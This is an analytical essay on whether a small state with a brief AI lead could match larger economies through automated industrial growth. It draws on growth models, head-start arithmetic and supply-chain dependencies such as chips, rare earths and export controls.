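An AI that could design a robot factory would still need people and materials to build it. In Israel, the government might have to move builders from housing to factories and ration electricity between factories and data centres. Better planning could reduce waste, but it would not settle who has to make the sacrifices. American aircraft manufacturers understood their contracts in 1940 but held out for better terms, and an AI developer or its suppliers could do the same.

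The United States also began with millions of unemployed people and many idle factories, which helped its output grow by more than 70% between 1939 and 1944. A small state with full employment would have to cut consumption, as the Soviet Union did in the 1930s, or free workers another way. AI might help by taking over office work, which would let office workers move to construction and assembly. American plants trained large numbers of inexperienced people to build aircraft, but this took months and required many experienced supervisors.

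Factories would probably still become more efficient as they produced more. AI could test many designs in simulation and pass a lesson from one robot to all the others at once, so it might need to build far fewer units than wartime plants did to reach the same efficiency. But AI would also keep finding better designs, and a state whose robot designs improved every week would have to choose between mass-producing an outdated robot and stopping the line to retool. American aircraft factories faced the same problem when combat experience led to constant design changes. They kept their assembly lines moving by sending finished planes to separate *modification centres*, which employed 45,000 people at their peak.

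Machine tools would be a bottleneck again. Robots need precise gears, bearings and motors, and existing machine tools have to make the first of them. Switzerland's strong machine-tool industry gives it an advantage over Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, but today's tools also need imported electronics and chips. If a new machine tool took six months to arrive, a six-month lead would be over before the tool could be used. The state would do better to start with the tools already in its factories, even if they were poorly suited to making robots.

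AI could help most with the shortage of engineers and managers. Ford needed a large staff to redraw the plans for the B-24, and AI could probably do much of that work in days. It could also plan production, check suppliers' drawings and guide new workers through unfamiliar tasks. A country of ten million people could then do as much engineering as its chips allowed, but it would have no more electricians or machinists until its first robots were working.

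## How fast a small economy could grow by automation

Once the first robots were working, they could help to build the next ones, and the shortage of electricians and machinists would ease. But a small state would have to grow a great deal to match a large one. The United States produced $30.8 trillion of output in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), which is 50.4 times the $611 billion that Israel produced, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Israel* (2026). Even if the American economy did not grow, Israel would have to double its output between five and six times to match it. The IMF expects Israel's economy to grow 4.5 percent in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF expects Israel's economy to grow 4.5 percent in 2026* (2026), and at that rate a single doubling would take almost 16 years.

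### From directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories full of robots, and finally controls machines built on an atomic scale.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but they wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch them and tell each one how to do the job better. AI also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good direction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI took over office work, the number of manual workers might also double. Multiplying these gives 12, which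 they round to ten.

This is probably too high, because the best firms tend to hire the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. Ten times as much useful labour also wouldn't produce ten times as many goods, since a steel mill needs ore, electricity and furnaces as well as well-directed staff. Still, a gain of this kind requires few new machines, which would suit a state with a short lead. A full tenfold rise would cut the American advantage over Israel from fiftyfold to fivefold, but the advantage would return once American workers had equally good AI to direct them.

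Growth can continue for much longer in the second stage, when robots build robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time from American manufacturing. It produces about half the value of its own buildings and machines each year, so it would double them in two years if it made nothing else. Construction delays and labour costs would lengthen this, but running factories day and night and managing them better could shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

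Their other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace could do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, and a fast-growing robot population would need new factories almost at once. This lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering then shortens it to about one year.

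In both cases, the adjustments are about as large as the estimate. The same appendix concludes that the real-world figure is likely "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers learn to cut costs. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. For robots, they think this would take between one and five doublings, and halving the cost of a robot would roughly double the rate at which robots multiply. In the third stage, the number of machines might double in days or weeks. As evidence, they cite fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. These animals show that such fast replication is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a machine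 that can do it.

### Binder's calculation

A robot factory can't grow faster than the industries that supply it. Binder therefore looked at the whole supply chain in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the detailed study behind his figure of annual doubling. He used the US government's *input-output tables*, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with other official figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

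With only one industry, the calculation would be short. For each dollar of annual output,

growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − worn-out capital replaced) / capital needed

Suppose an industry needs 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings for each dollar of annual output. Of that dollar, 45 cents goes to materials and power and 10 cents to replacing old machines. If the industry reinvests the remaining 45 cents, it grows at a rate of 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, an economy growing at this rate doubles in 0.69 / 0.6, or just under 1.2 years.

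With many industries, they all have to grow together, or machinery makers would soon run out of steel. Binder writes this as

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs they use up, D the capital they replace, K the capital they need and g the growth rate. He looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest g. This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. People consume nothing in the basic version, and all output goes back into production.

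In the resulting economy, construction rises from about 5% of American output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

Binder then replaces the workers with robots and AI. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of more than a hundred people. These costs hardly slow growth, because robots and chips are a small part of everything the economy has to build. The table adds these costs and his other corrections one at a time. In the first column of results, plants run day and night with normal stoppages, and in the second, every machine runs every hour of the week.

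| Included in the calculation | Day-and-night running | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year; 10 months to double | 1.38 a year; 6 months |
| + robots and AI servers | 0.79; 11 months | 1.26; 7 months |
| + higher mining and energy costs | 0.70; 12 months | 1.20; 7 months |
| + construction and delivery delays | 0.59; 1.2 years | 0.95; 9 months |
| + household consumption | 0.32; 2.2 years | 0.57; 1.2 years |

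Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns. The delays in the fourth row average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, as current best practice. Before he adds higher mining costs, two-year delays for buildings alone would cut the day-and-night growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

Consumption makes a larger difference than delays do, and a government can influence it. If full reinvestment produced a growth rate of 0.59 a year, and Israel reinvested everything while the United States reinvested half, Israel would need about 13 years to catch up from one-fiftieth of the size. Its people would have to accept wartime living standards throughout.

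Binder also ran a simpler version of the calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and no delays. The countries include several small states and the slightly larger Netherlands.

| Country | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Norway | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Sweden | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Denmark | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 |
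| Finland | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 |

On these figures, a small country's industry could multiply about as fast as America's. Ireland's figure was 1.14, but Binder discarded it because multinationals report profits there that Irish factories did not earn. Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 18 countries.

The country rates depend heavily on Binder's assumption of a closed economy, in which Norway, for example, would have to make every machine tool, motor and chip that its factories used. The United States could come fairly close to doing this. A small state makes only a narrow range of goods and imports the rest, so the table shows how productive its methods are but not what it could achieve alone. Trade could in principle remove the problem, as long as foreign suppliers kept selling.

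### The slow first doubling

No country could start at the maximum growth rate, because its existing industries are in the wrong proportions. The American economy has too many shops and offices and too few machinery plants to grow that fast. Binder modelled the shift to the right proportions industry by industry and found that it would take several years.

In one model, household consumption stays at its present level and a planner directs all other output toward growth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a small base. Electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive for what they produce. Even with full reinvestment, plants running day and night and no construction delays, energy output takes at least 2.4 years to double, or about four with realistic delays. The next doubling then takes only about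 two more years.

Every industry uses energy, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts saved a few months at most. Most of those buildings are housing, which people still live in and is poorly suited to use as factories.

A small state with a six-month lead would spend all six months in this first phase. By the end, it might have twice as many machine tools, which would be useful, but its economy would not be much larger. Israel may also start further behind than the United States, because it earns much of its export income from software and other services and has little heavy industry to expand.

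### What a head start is worth

Suppose a small state grows at full speed from the first day. A rival does not grow during the head start but grows just as fast afterwards. The small state's size relative to the rival then rises by a factor of

2^(L / d)

where L is the length of the head start and d is the doubling time. The gain is permanent as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

An economy that doubles every 1.2 years grows by a factor of only 1.33 in six months. After that growth in Israel, the US economy would still be 38 times the size of Israel's. To match a rival 50 times its size, a small state needs log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. To match the United States, Israel needs 5.65. Singapore, which produced $604 billion in 2025 according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Singapore* (2026), needs 5.67, so the following table is almost the same for both.

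| Doubling time | Israel's relative gain in six months | American economy compared with Israel's afterwards | Head start needed for equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 1.17 times | 43 times | 12.4 years |
| 1.2 years | 1.33 times | 38 times | 6.8 years |
| 9 months | 1.59 times | 32 times | 4.2 years |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 18 times | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.8 times | 5.7 months |

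Israel would have to double its output about every 32 days to catch up in six months. The four-month row is the fast end of Binder's estimate for an economy that redesigns its production around cheap robot labour, using only technology that exists or once existed. Even at that rate, Israel would need a head start of nearly two years.

Learning could make the requirement easier to meet. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of output, which is Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole, Israel could start with a doubling time of 58 days and still catch up in six months. But that starting pace is more than seven times as fast as Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years. If Israel started at 1.2 years and learned at the same rate, it would need 3.8 years to catch up.

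Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That could decide a war between two countries of similar size, but Israel with the same head start would still produce only about a thirteenth as much as the United States.

### Why larger economies might grow faster

Size has no effect on the growth rate in Binder's model, which is generous to small states. Davidson's basic argument that the biggest economy pulls away rests on a different equation:

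Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant measuring how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. This pattern is called *hyperbolic growth*. Davidson's reason for it is that a country with advanced AI can turn its output into more labour, including more researchers, and so improve its technology faster as it grows.

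If the American economy starts out growing at 50% a year, an economy one-fiftieth the size with the same k starts at 1%. After a year, the American economy has doubled and is 99 times as large as the other, which has grown by 1%. After 1.9 years, it is about 980 times as large. The equation gives infinite output after two years, which is impossible. Physical limits would end the process earlier, but long after the small country had fallen too far behind to catch up.

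A six-month head start would add about half a per cent to the small country's output. To match American growth from the start, it would need a k fifty times as high, which in practice means far better technology.

Davidson explains in his essay for Forethought that trade changes the argument, because when countries share goods and ideas, the size that matters is that of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He therefore sets the condition at more than half of world output. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which makes Israel's share 0.5%. Even if no other country grew, Israel's output would have to double 7.6 times to pass half of the world total. Doing so in six months would require a doubling every 24 days.

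Davidson thinks an AI lead could lift the United States over the threshold, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach about 70%. The same relative rise would bring Israel's share to 4%.

A small state could also belong to a group that held more than half of world output, and America and its allies already hold that much. This would bring it wealth but not much independence. Davidson also worries that if 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to their partners. He thinks shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this. But a member with 0.5% of the output would have little power to enforce such promises.

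### Buying machines with AI income

The calculations so far assume that the small state grows only from what it already has. Its best way to grow faster is to sell AI services to the world and buy machines with the proceeds. The head-start formula would then understate its growth, because the starting stock of machines would no longer depend on the size of its economy.

Binder has a simple model of an automated sector that receives machines from outside. If outsiders supply S dollars' worth a year, and the sector reinvests everything at growth rate g, then after t years its capital is

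K(t) = (S / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

He applied it to the United States. If Americans put 13% of their output into the new sector, about what they now spend on physical capital, output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. Given enough time, the growth rate matters much more than the size of the initial investment.

Over six months, by contrast, a country would buy most of its new capital rather than build it. Suppose Israel earned $500 billion a year from AI, more than seven times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and spent it all on foreign machines. With a growth rate of 0.59 a year, it would have $291 billion of new capital after six months, of which it would have bought $250 billion and its machines would have built $41 billion. If three dollars of capital yield a dollar of output a year, Israel's output would rise by about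 16%.

That would still be an extraordinary result for six months, and the effect would be larger over a longer period. On the same assumptions, the income would cut the time Israel took to double its output from four and a half years to less than two. But to match the United States within six months, Israel would have to buy machines at a rate of more than $150 trillion a year, which is more than the entire world's output.

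Shortages would also limit what the money could buy. Machinery is only about 1% of American output today, and manufacturers everywhere would want more of it. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise early in the boom as investors compete for them. A small state with enormous AI income could outbid many buyers if the suppliers' governments allowed the sales.

Davidson worked through a similar purchase by a company. He generously supposed that it bought $1 trillion of physical capital and then had nine months before rivals caught up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company's capital would have to double nine times, once a month, which gives

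$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

At Davidson's own estimate of a one-year doubling time, the company would end up with about $1.7 trillion instead. He would have bet against monthly doublings "immediately after AGI", meaning as soon as AI could do all human cognitive work.

In the comments under the Forethought essay, readers on the forum LessWrong persuaded Davidson that he had started his timeline too early. By the end of the software intelligence explosion, the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He then thought the most plausible route to success was a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that began at one month and kept falling.

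The last condition matters most. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If growth sped up at the rate of learning typical of the whole economy, the company would pass the rest of the world in about four months. By then its industry, including mines and power stations, would be doubling in less than three days. If learning were slower, with the growth rate doubling after every five doublings, the company would need about five and a half months, and its doubling time would fall to one week. In both cases the company succeeds only because it starts with monthly doublings, which no heavy industry has come close to.

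Davidson had also worried that if the company fell short, the rest of the world would have more machines and equally good AI. In its next doubling, the rest of the world would then build more than the company ever had, learn more from doing so, and overtake it in technology too. He later qualified this, because smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and the company might learn more from several short rounds of building than the rest of the world would from one large one. By the same reasoning, a small state that gets most of the way and then loses its lead in AI may not keep its lead in industry either.

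### Economists' objections

Most of the economists' objections concern whether rapid growth will happen at all. Binder answers several of them well, but his answers often depend on having plenty of time, which a small state would lack.

One objection is *cost disease*, the tendency of services that still need people, such as childcare, to grow more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. These services can then make up most of an economy's measured value and hold down its growth. Binder accepts this but replies that cost disease does not stop factories from producing more goods, which is a good answer for a state that wants industrial power.

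Others argue that growth depends on new ideas, which are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects an intelligence explosion, but criticises projections of explosive growth for relying on endogenous growth theory, in which an economy's own investment and research drive its progress. This criticism is a problem for Davidson's hyperbolic equation, but less so for Binder's model, in which the economy does no research and grows by building more of the same machines.

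A third group points to tasks that machines can't do. Binder replies that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers released from the other nineteen could take it over, so production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He expects that AI would have learned the remaining tasks by then. But Israel's production would have to grow fiftyfold to match that of the United States, so Israel would run short of workers while its economy was still less than half the size of the American one. Those workers would also have to change jobs within months.

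Binder's reply about slow adoption has the same problem. He calls a few years of delay a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a small state with a six-month lead would lose that whole lead to a one-year delay.

Regulation is the one obstacle that might help a small state. Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some country would always accept the profits. If the United States and China both restricted robots for seven years and a small state did not, its economy could grow to the size of theirs even if it took 1.2 years to double. The small state would need only AI as good as theirs and fewer restrictions on using it, not a seven-year lead in AI. But this would work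 only if the great powers neither changed their rules nor interfered during those seven years.

Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about its likelihood, as the person who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented. A maximum growth rate is the fastest growth that known production methods allow, and most economies grow far more slowly than that. Binder expects faster growth mainly because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind competitors that reinvested more.

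### Kokotajlo's case for much faster growth

Binder assumes today's technology, but Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would invent much better machines within months, so the time it takes to build a present-day factory would hardly matter.

He described one way this could happen in under three months. The leading developer would first continue the intelligence explosion until its AIs were far better than human scientists at designing tiny self-replicating machines. The AIs would work out as much of the theory as possible in advance. The developer would then pay to use perhaps thousands of biology and physics laboratories around the world, where the AIs would run only the experiments they needed, many at once, and build the best designs. Kokotajlo put the chance of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

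Kokotajlo admitted that this sounds like science fiction, but said that nuclear weapons would have sounded just as strange before they existed, as would a mobile phone to somebody in 1925. These examples show that surprising technologies do arrive, but they all took years of work to get from theory to mass production. He would answer that humans did that work. The real disagreement is over whether much better thinking could replace most of the trial and error, and no past invention can settle that.

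If he is right, a small population would stop being much of a handicap. A fiftyfold difference in size takes 5.65 doublings to close, however long each doubling takes. If each took 1.2 years, the United States could start almost seven years after Israel and still match it. If machines doubled every week, the United States would have to start within 40 days of Israel. Machines that small would also need little land or steel at first, and Kokotajlo's plan uses rented laboratories abroad, so even the first experiments would not require a large industrial country.

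Davidson was unsure whether physical capital could double in less than three months soon after an intelligence explosion. He thought doubling this fast was more likely if the explosion came later, because robotics would have more time to improve first. A small state would gain less from the delay than it might hope, because its rivals would also start with better robots.

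## Dependence on foreign supply chains

Even Kokotajlo's fastest route begins in rented laboratories abroad, and a slower route would need imported chips, motors and fuel for years. The most dangerous imports to depend on come from *chokepoints*, steps in a supply chain controlled by so few companies that one of them can halt the rest of the chain.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

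Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip used in many of today's data centres, depends on suppliers in at least six places. The table gives approximate shares for 2025.

| Step | Leading companies | Based in | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | more than half of AI computing power |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | three-quarters |
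| Most advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | all |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | nine-tenths of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | four-fifths |
| Insulating film for packaging | Ajinomoto | Japan | more than nine-tenths |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | United States, Germany, Japan | at least three-quarters |

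Nvidia designs the chip mainly in California. Its staff in Israel, many of whom joined when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, design much of the equipment that links thousands of chips together. Israel has expertise at this step, but the designs belong to an American company.

TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon in Taiwan, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine costs about $200 million, and ASML ships around fifty a year. The machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and a light source that ASML developed in San Diego. TSMC also buys etching and inspection machines from the United States, and most of its light-sensitive chemicals from Japan. A silicon wafer spends three to four months in the factory.

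To package Nvidia's Blackwell processor, TSMC mounts two large silicon dies on one base beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them in use. TSMC started making Blackwell dies in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to ship the first ones to Taiwan for packaging.

Taiwanese companies also assemble most of the world's AI servers. The data centres that house them need transformers, switchgear, cooling and a power supply. In 2025, buyers were waiting two years or more for large transformers and often longer for gas turbines. Switzerland is strong in transformers because Hitachi Energy, one of the largest manufacturers, has its headquarters in Zurich, although its owner is Japanese.

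### The parts of a robot

Robots need less exotic parts than AI chips do, and more companies make them, but many of those companies are in China.

Machine tools come mainly from China, Japan and Germany, with smaller industries in Italy, Taiwan and Switzerland. Many of these tools run on controllers from Fanuc of Japan or Siemens of Germany. The precision gears in a robot's joints are harder to replace, and two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led that market. China makes about four-fifths of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and an even larger share of the materials inside them.

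Compact electric motors use magnets made with *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The International Energy Agency put China's share of the strongest permanent magnets at 94% in 2024. Estonia has had a magnet factory since 2025, with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year, less than 1% of world output.

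A company can avoid Chinese parts if it is willing to pay more. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's humanoid robots would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A state with a large AI income could afford the higher price, provided the other suppliers had enough parts to sell.

### Why a small state has more to lose

In an essay for Forethought about the United States, Davidson grants that no country could make advanced chips alone without a huge short-term loss of productivity. He imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. Output might fall to a third of its previous level in every country, which would leave the United States with more than half of the new total. Because it could survive without trade, it might not need to stop trading, and could instead negotiate terms that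 let it keep trading and still outgrow other countries.

The same break in trade would be far worse for Israel. The rest of the world would lose only half a per cent of its trading partners' output, while Israel's own output might fall to a third of its previous level. The American economy would then be about 150 times the size of Israel's, rather than 50. Israel's economy would have to double another 1.6 times to recover, which would take almost two years if each doubling took 1.2 years. Davidson suggests that the loss could be brief in an economy that doubles every week. Israel would recover in 11 days at that speed, but it would first have to reach that speed without imports.

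The table gives approximate figures for recent years.

| Country | Imports of goods and services as a share of output | Energy from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 27% | about half, mostly oil and coal |
| Switzerland | 60% | about 70%, counting nuclear fuel |
| Singapore | 140% | nearly all |
| United States | 14% | exports more than it imports |

Singapore's imports exceed its output because it processes or resells much of what it buys. Israel looks fairly self-sufficient, partly because it has its own gas fields and partly because so much of its economy consists of services. It would import much more if it were trying to build millions of robots.

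### What would fail first

Even cheap parts can run out within weeks. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, at the end of September 2025. Nexperia makes simple chips that often cost a few cents, and it packages most of them in China. China barred the export of the chips packaged there on 4 October, and by the end of the month Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico because it had run out of them. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

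The estimates below assume that all imports stop on one day and that the state has made no special preparations.

| Input | Start of serious shortage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rented abroad | the same day | a foreign government can order the owner to cut off access |
| Specialised factory parts | three to six weeks | factories keep small stocks, as the Nexperia case showed |
| Oil and gas | a few weeks to five months | the size of emergency stocks |
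| Spare parts for machine tools | six months to two years | parts wear out at different times |
| AI chips already in the country | several years | chips fail slowly |

Fuel stocks differ widely among small states. Switzerland requires importers to hold enough petrol, diesel and heating oil for four and a half months. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from imported gas, and if imports stopped it would have to rely on whatever its power companies had stored. Israel could keep most of its power stations running on its own gas unless the offshore platforms were attacked.

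The chips would outlast almost everything else. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, even if every fault destroyed a chip, about 9% would be lost each year and three-quarters would still work after three years. Many such faults need only a restart or a repair. A state cut off from suppliers could therefore keep running its best AI for years if it had the model weights, power and cooling, although its rivals would keep adding chips.

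Those chips could also direct many robots. On Binder's assumption about how much thinking one AI server can do, a million robots would need fewer than 10,000 servers. A state with 1% of the world's compute has the equivalent of about 21,000 servers with eight H100s each, so it could direct that many robots without importing more, though it would have to divert some servers from AI research. The robots also need small chips to control their motors and sensors. These are cheap and many countries make them, but the robots could not move without them. A blockaded state could therefore keep running its AI systems long after its growth had stopped.

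### American rules on foreign goods

A supplier that wants to sell may still need permission from the US government. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States controls certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. US officials decide which buyers, countries and uses the rule covers. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip.

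In May 2020, the United States restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and had 120 days to finish those already in production. Huawei stockpiled what it could, but its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It sold no phone with a new advanced chip of its own until August 2023, and the Chinese factory that made that chip relied on older ASML machines it had already imported. Huawei had a home market of 1.4 billion people and a government willing to spend heavily on replacements, neither of which an Israeli developer would have under the same restriction.

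Small states friendly to the United States can face such rules too. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on AI chips that took effect four days later. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop restricted countries from using American computing power through data centres elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

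The rule exempts qualifying customers that are headquartered in the United States or whose parent company is. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Singapore with chips without a licence, while a Singaporean developer would have to apply for one. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. A small state that designed its own AI chip to avoid depending on Nvidia would face this obstacle in having it made at TSMC.

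The data centre controls also limit which customers a small state can serve. A data centre that uses controlled chips needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The state might have to choose between income from Chinese customers and access to American chips.

### Pax Silica

Singapore signed an agreement with the United States on protecting AI supply chains on the day that BIS released the rule. The agreement came from *Pax Silica*, a group that the United States set up in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI more secure. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists the founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined in June, when the Commission signed on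 its behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The ten signatories of the November agreement, called the San Francisco Declaration, include Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the ten agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposed five working groups. The listed technologies include materials, components and know-how that could give hostile actors military advantages or economic leverage if they acquired them.

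Membership doesn't guarantee that a state will receive anything. The declaration is a political commitment that creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, which is less than the price of one of ASML's newest machines. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money the government had committed or spent.

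In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends its value. For a small state with an AI lead, the American focus would matter most. Pax Silica might help Israel buy minerals while Israel's plans suited Washington, but the same contacts would help Washington organise a refusal to sell if it opposed those plans.

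One of its projects could also make secret purchases harder. The State Department has proposed a system that would use AI to check cargo records for sensitive goods, beginning in Panama, with up to $50 million available. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that anyone had begun to build it.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has written rules much like the American ones. In October 2025, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) required foreign companies to get the Chinese commerce ministry's permission before exporting certain goods made outside China. The rule covered items in which listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, or $30 of a $30,000 component. The ministry would in principle refuse permission for exports to foreign military users.

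China suspended these controls in November 2025 after talks with the United States. A year later it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also paused, until 27 January, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept a ban on sales to American military users. A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November brought no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

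The truce did not cover the licences that China introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths. The law firm Pillsbury observed late that year that China had announced no change to them, and Global Rift confirms that they remain in force. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot.

Chinese magnet exporters need a separate licence for each case, so China can slow deliveries to one country without announcing an embargo. The application also lets officials ask what the buyer is making, so a small state that suddenly ordered magnets for a million robots would reveal its plans to China.

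### Could a superintelligence get around ASML?

Davidson thought ASML could bargain hard with a leading AI developer because ASML's knowledge would still be valuable. A superintelligence might design a much better lithography machine, but it would do so faster with help from the people who build the current ones. If ASML instead waited six months to work with a trailing developer, the partnership would help that developer make up part of the gap.

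Besides a purchase, bribery or theft, Kokotajlo suggested that the developer could pay ASML's suppliers enough to supply it instead. He thought the developer could then build its own machines in less than six months. He considered ASML close to the best example of a monopoly that might refuse to sell. Makers of robots, parts and raw materials have more competitors and would find it harder to refuse together.

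Davidson replied that theft would probably fail, because companies like ASML already guard against it. They keep data on machines with no internet connection, and much of the important knowledge is in their employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would also take many months, because ASML built its factories from many years of those suppliers' output. He granted that a superintelligence with extraordinary skill at strategy and persuasion could capture more of the gains.

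Buying ASML would be slow even with unlimited money. Investors valued it at around $500 billion at the start of 2026, and Dutch ministers can block the sale of a company with such sensitive technology. Other governments would want to review the sale too. In 2019 the American company Applied Materials agreed to buy Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, but it abandoned the deal 20 months later because China had not approved it. A superintelligence could prepare the applications quickly, but the buyer would still need regulators to approve them.

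Davidson's argument about waiting is more convincing than Kokotajlo's. Refusing one small customer for six months would cost ASML almost nothing, because it could keep selling to all the others, but the small state would lose its entire lead. Kokotajlo's position is stronger if the developer can stop followers from catching up, for instance by sabotage, because ASML would then have nobody else to wait for. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against his view. Sabotage would also turn a trade dispute into an attack on another country's AI industry.

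A state seeking a six-month lead would want finished chips, so it would have to bargain with Nvidia and TSMC. ASML's lithography machines may matter less, because a new chip factory takes two years or more to build and a wafer then takes months to pass through it. The state could try to outbid Nvidia's other customers for chips already in production, but that would depend far more on American permission than on price.

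### Small states that own a chokepoint

A state that controls a supply-chain chokepoint has bargaining power. The Netherlands accounts for only slightly more of the world's economic output than Taiwan does, and a long production stoppage in either would damage the whole AI industry.

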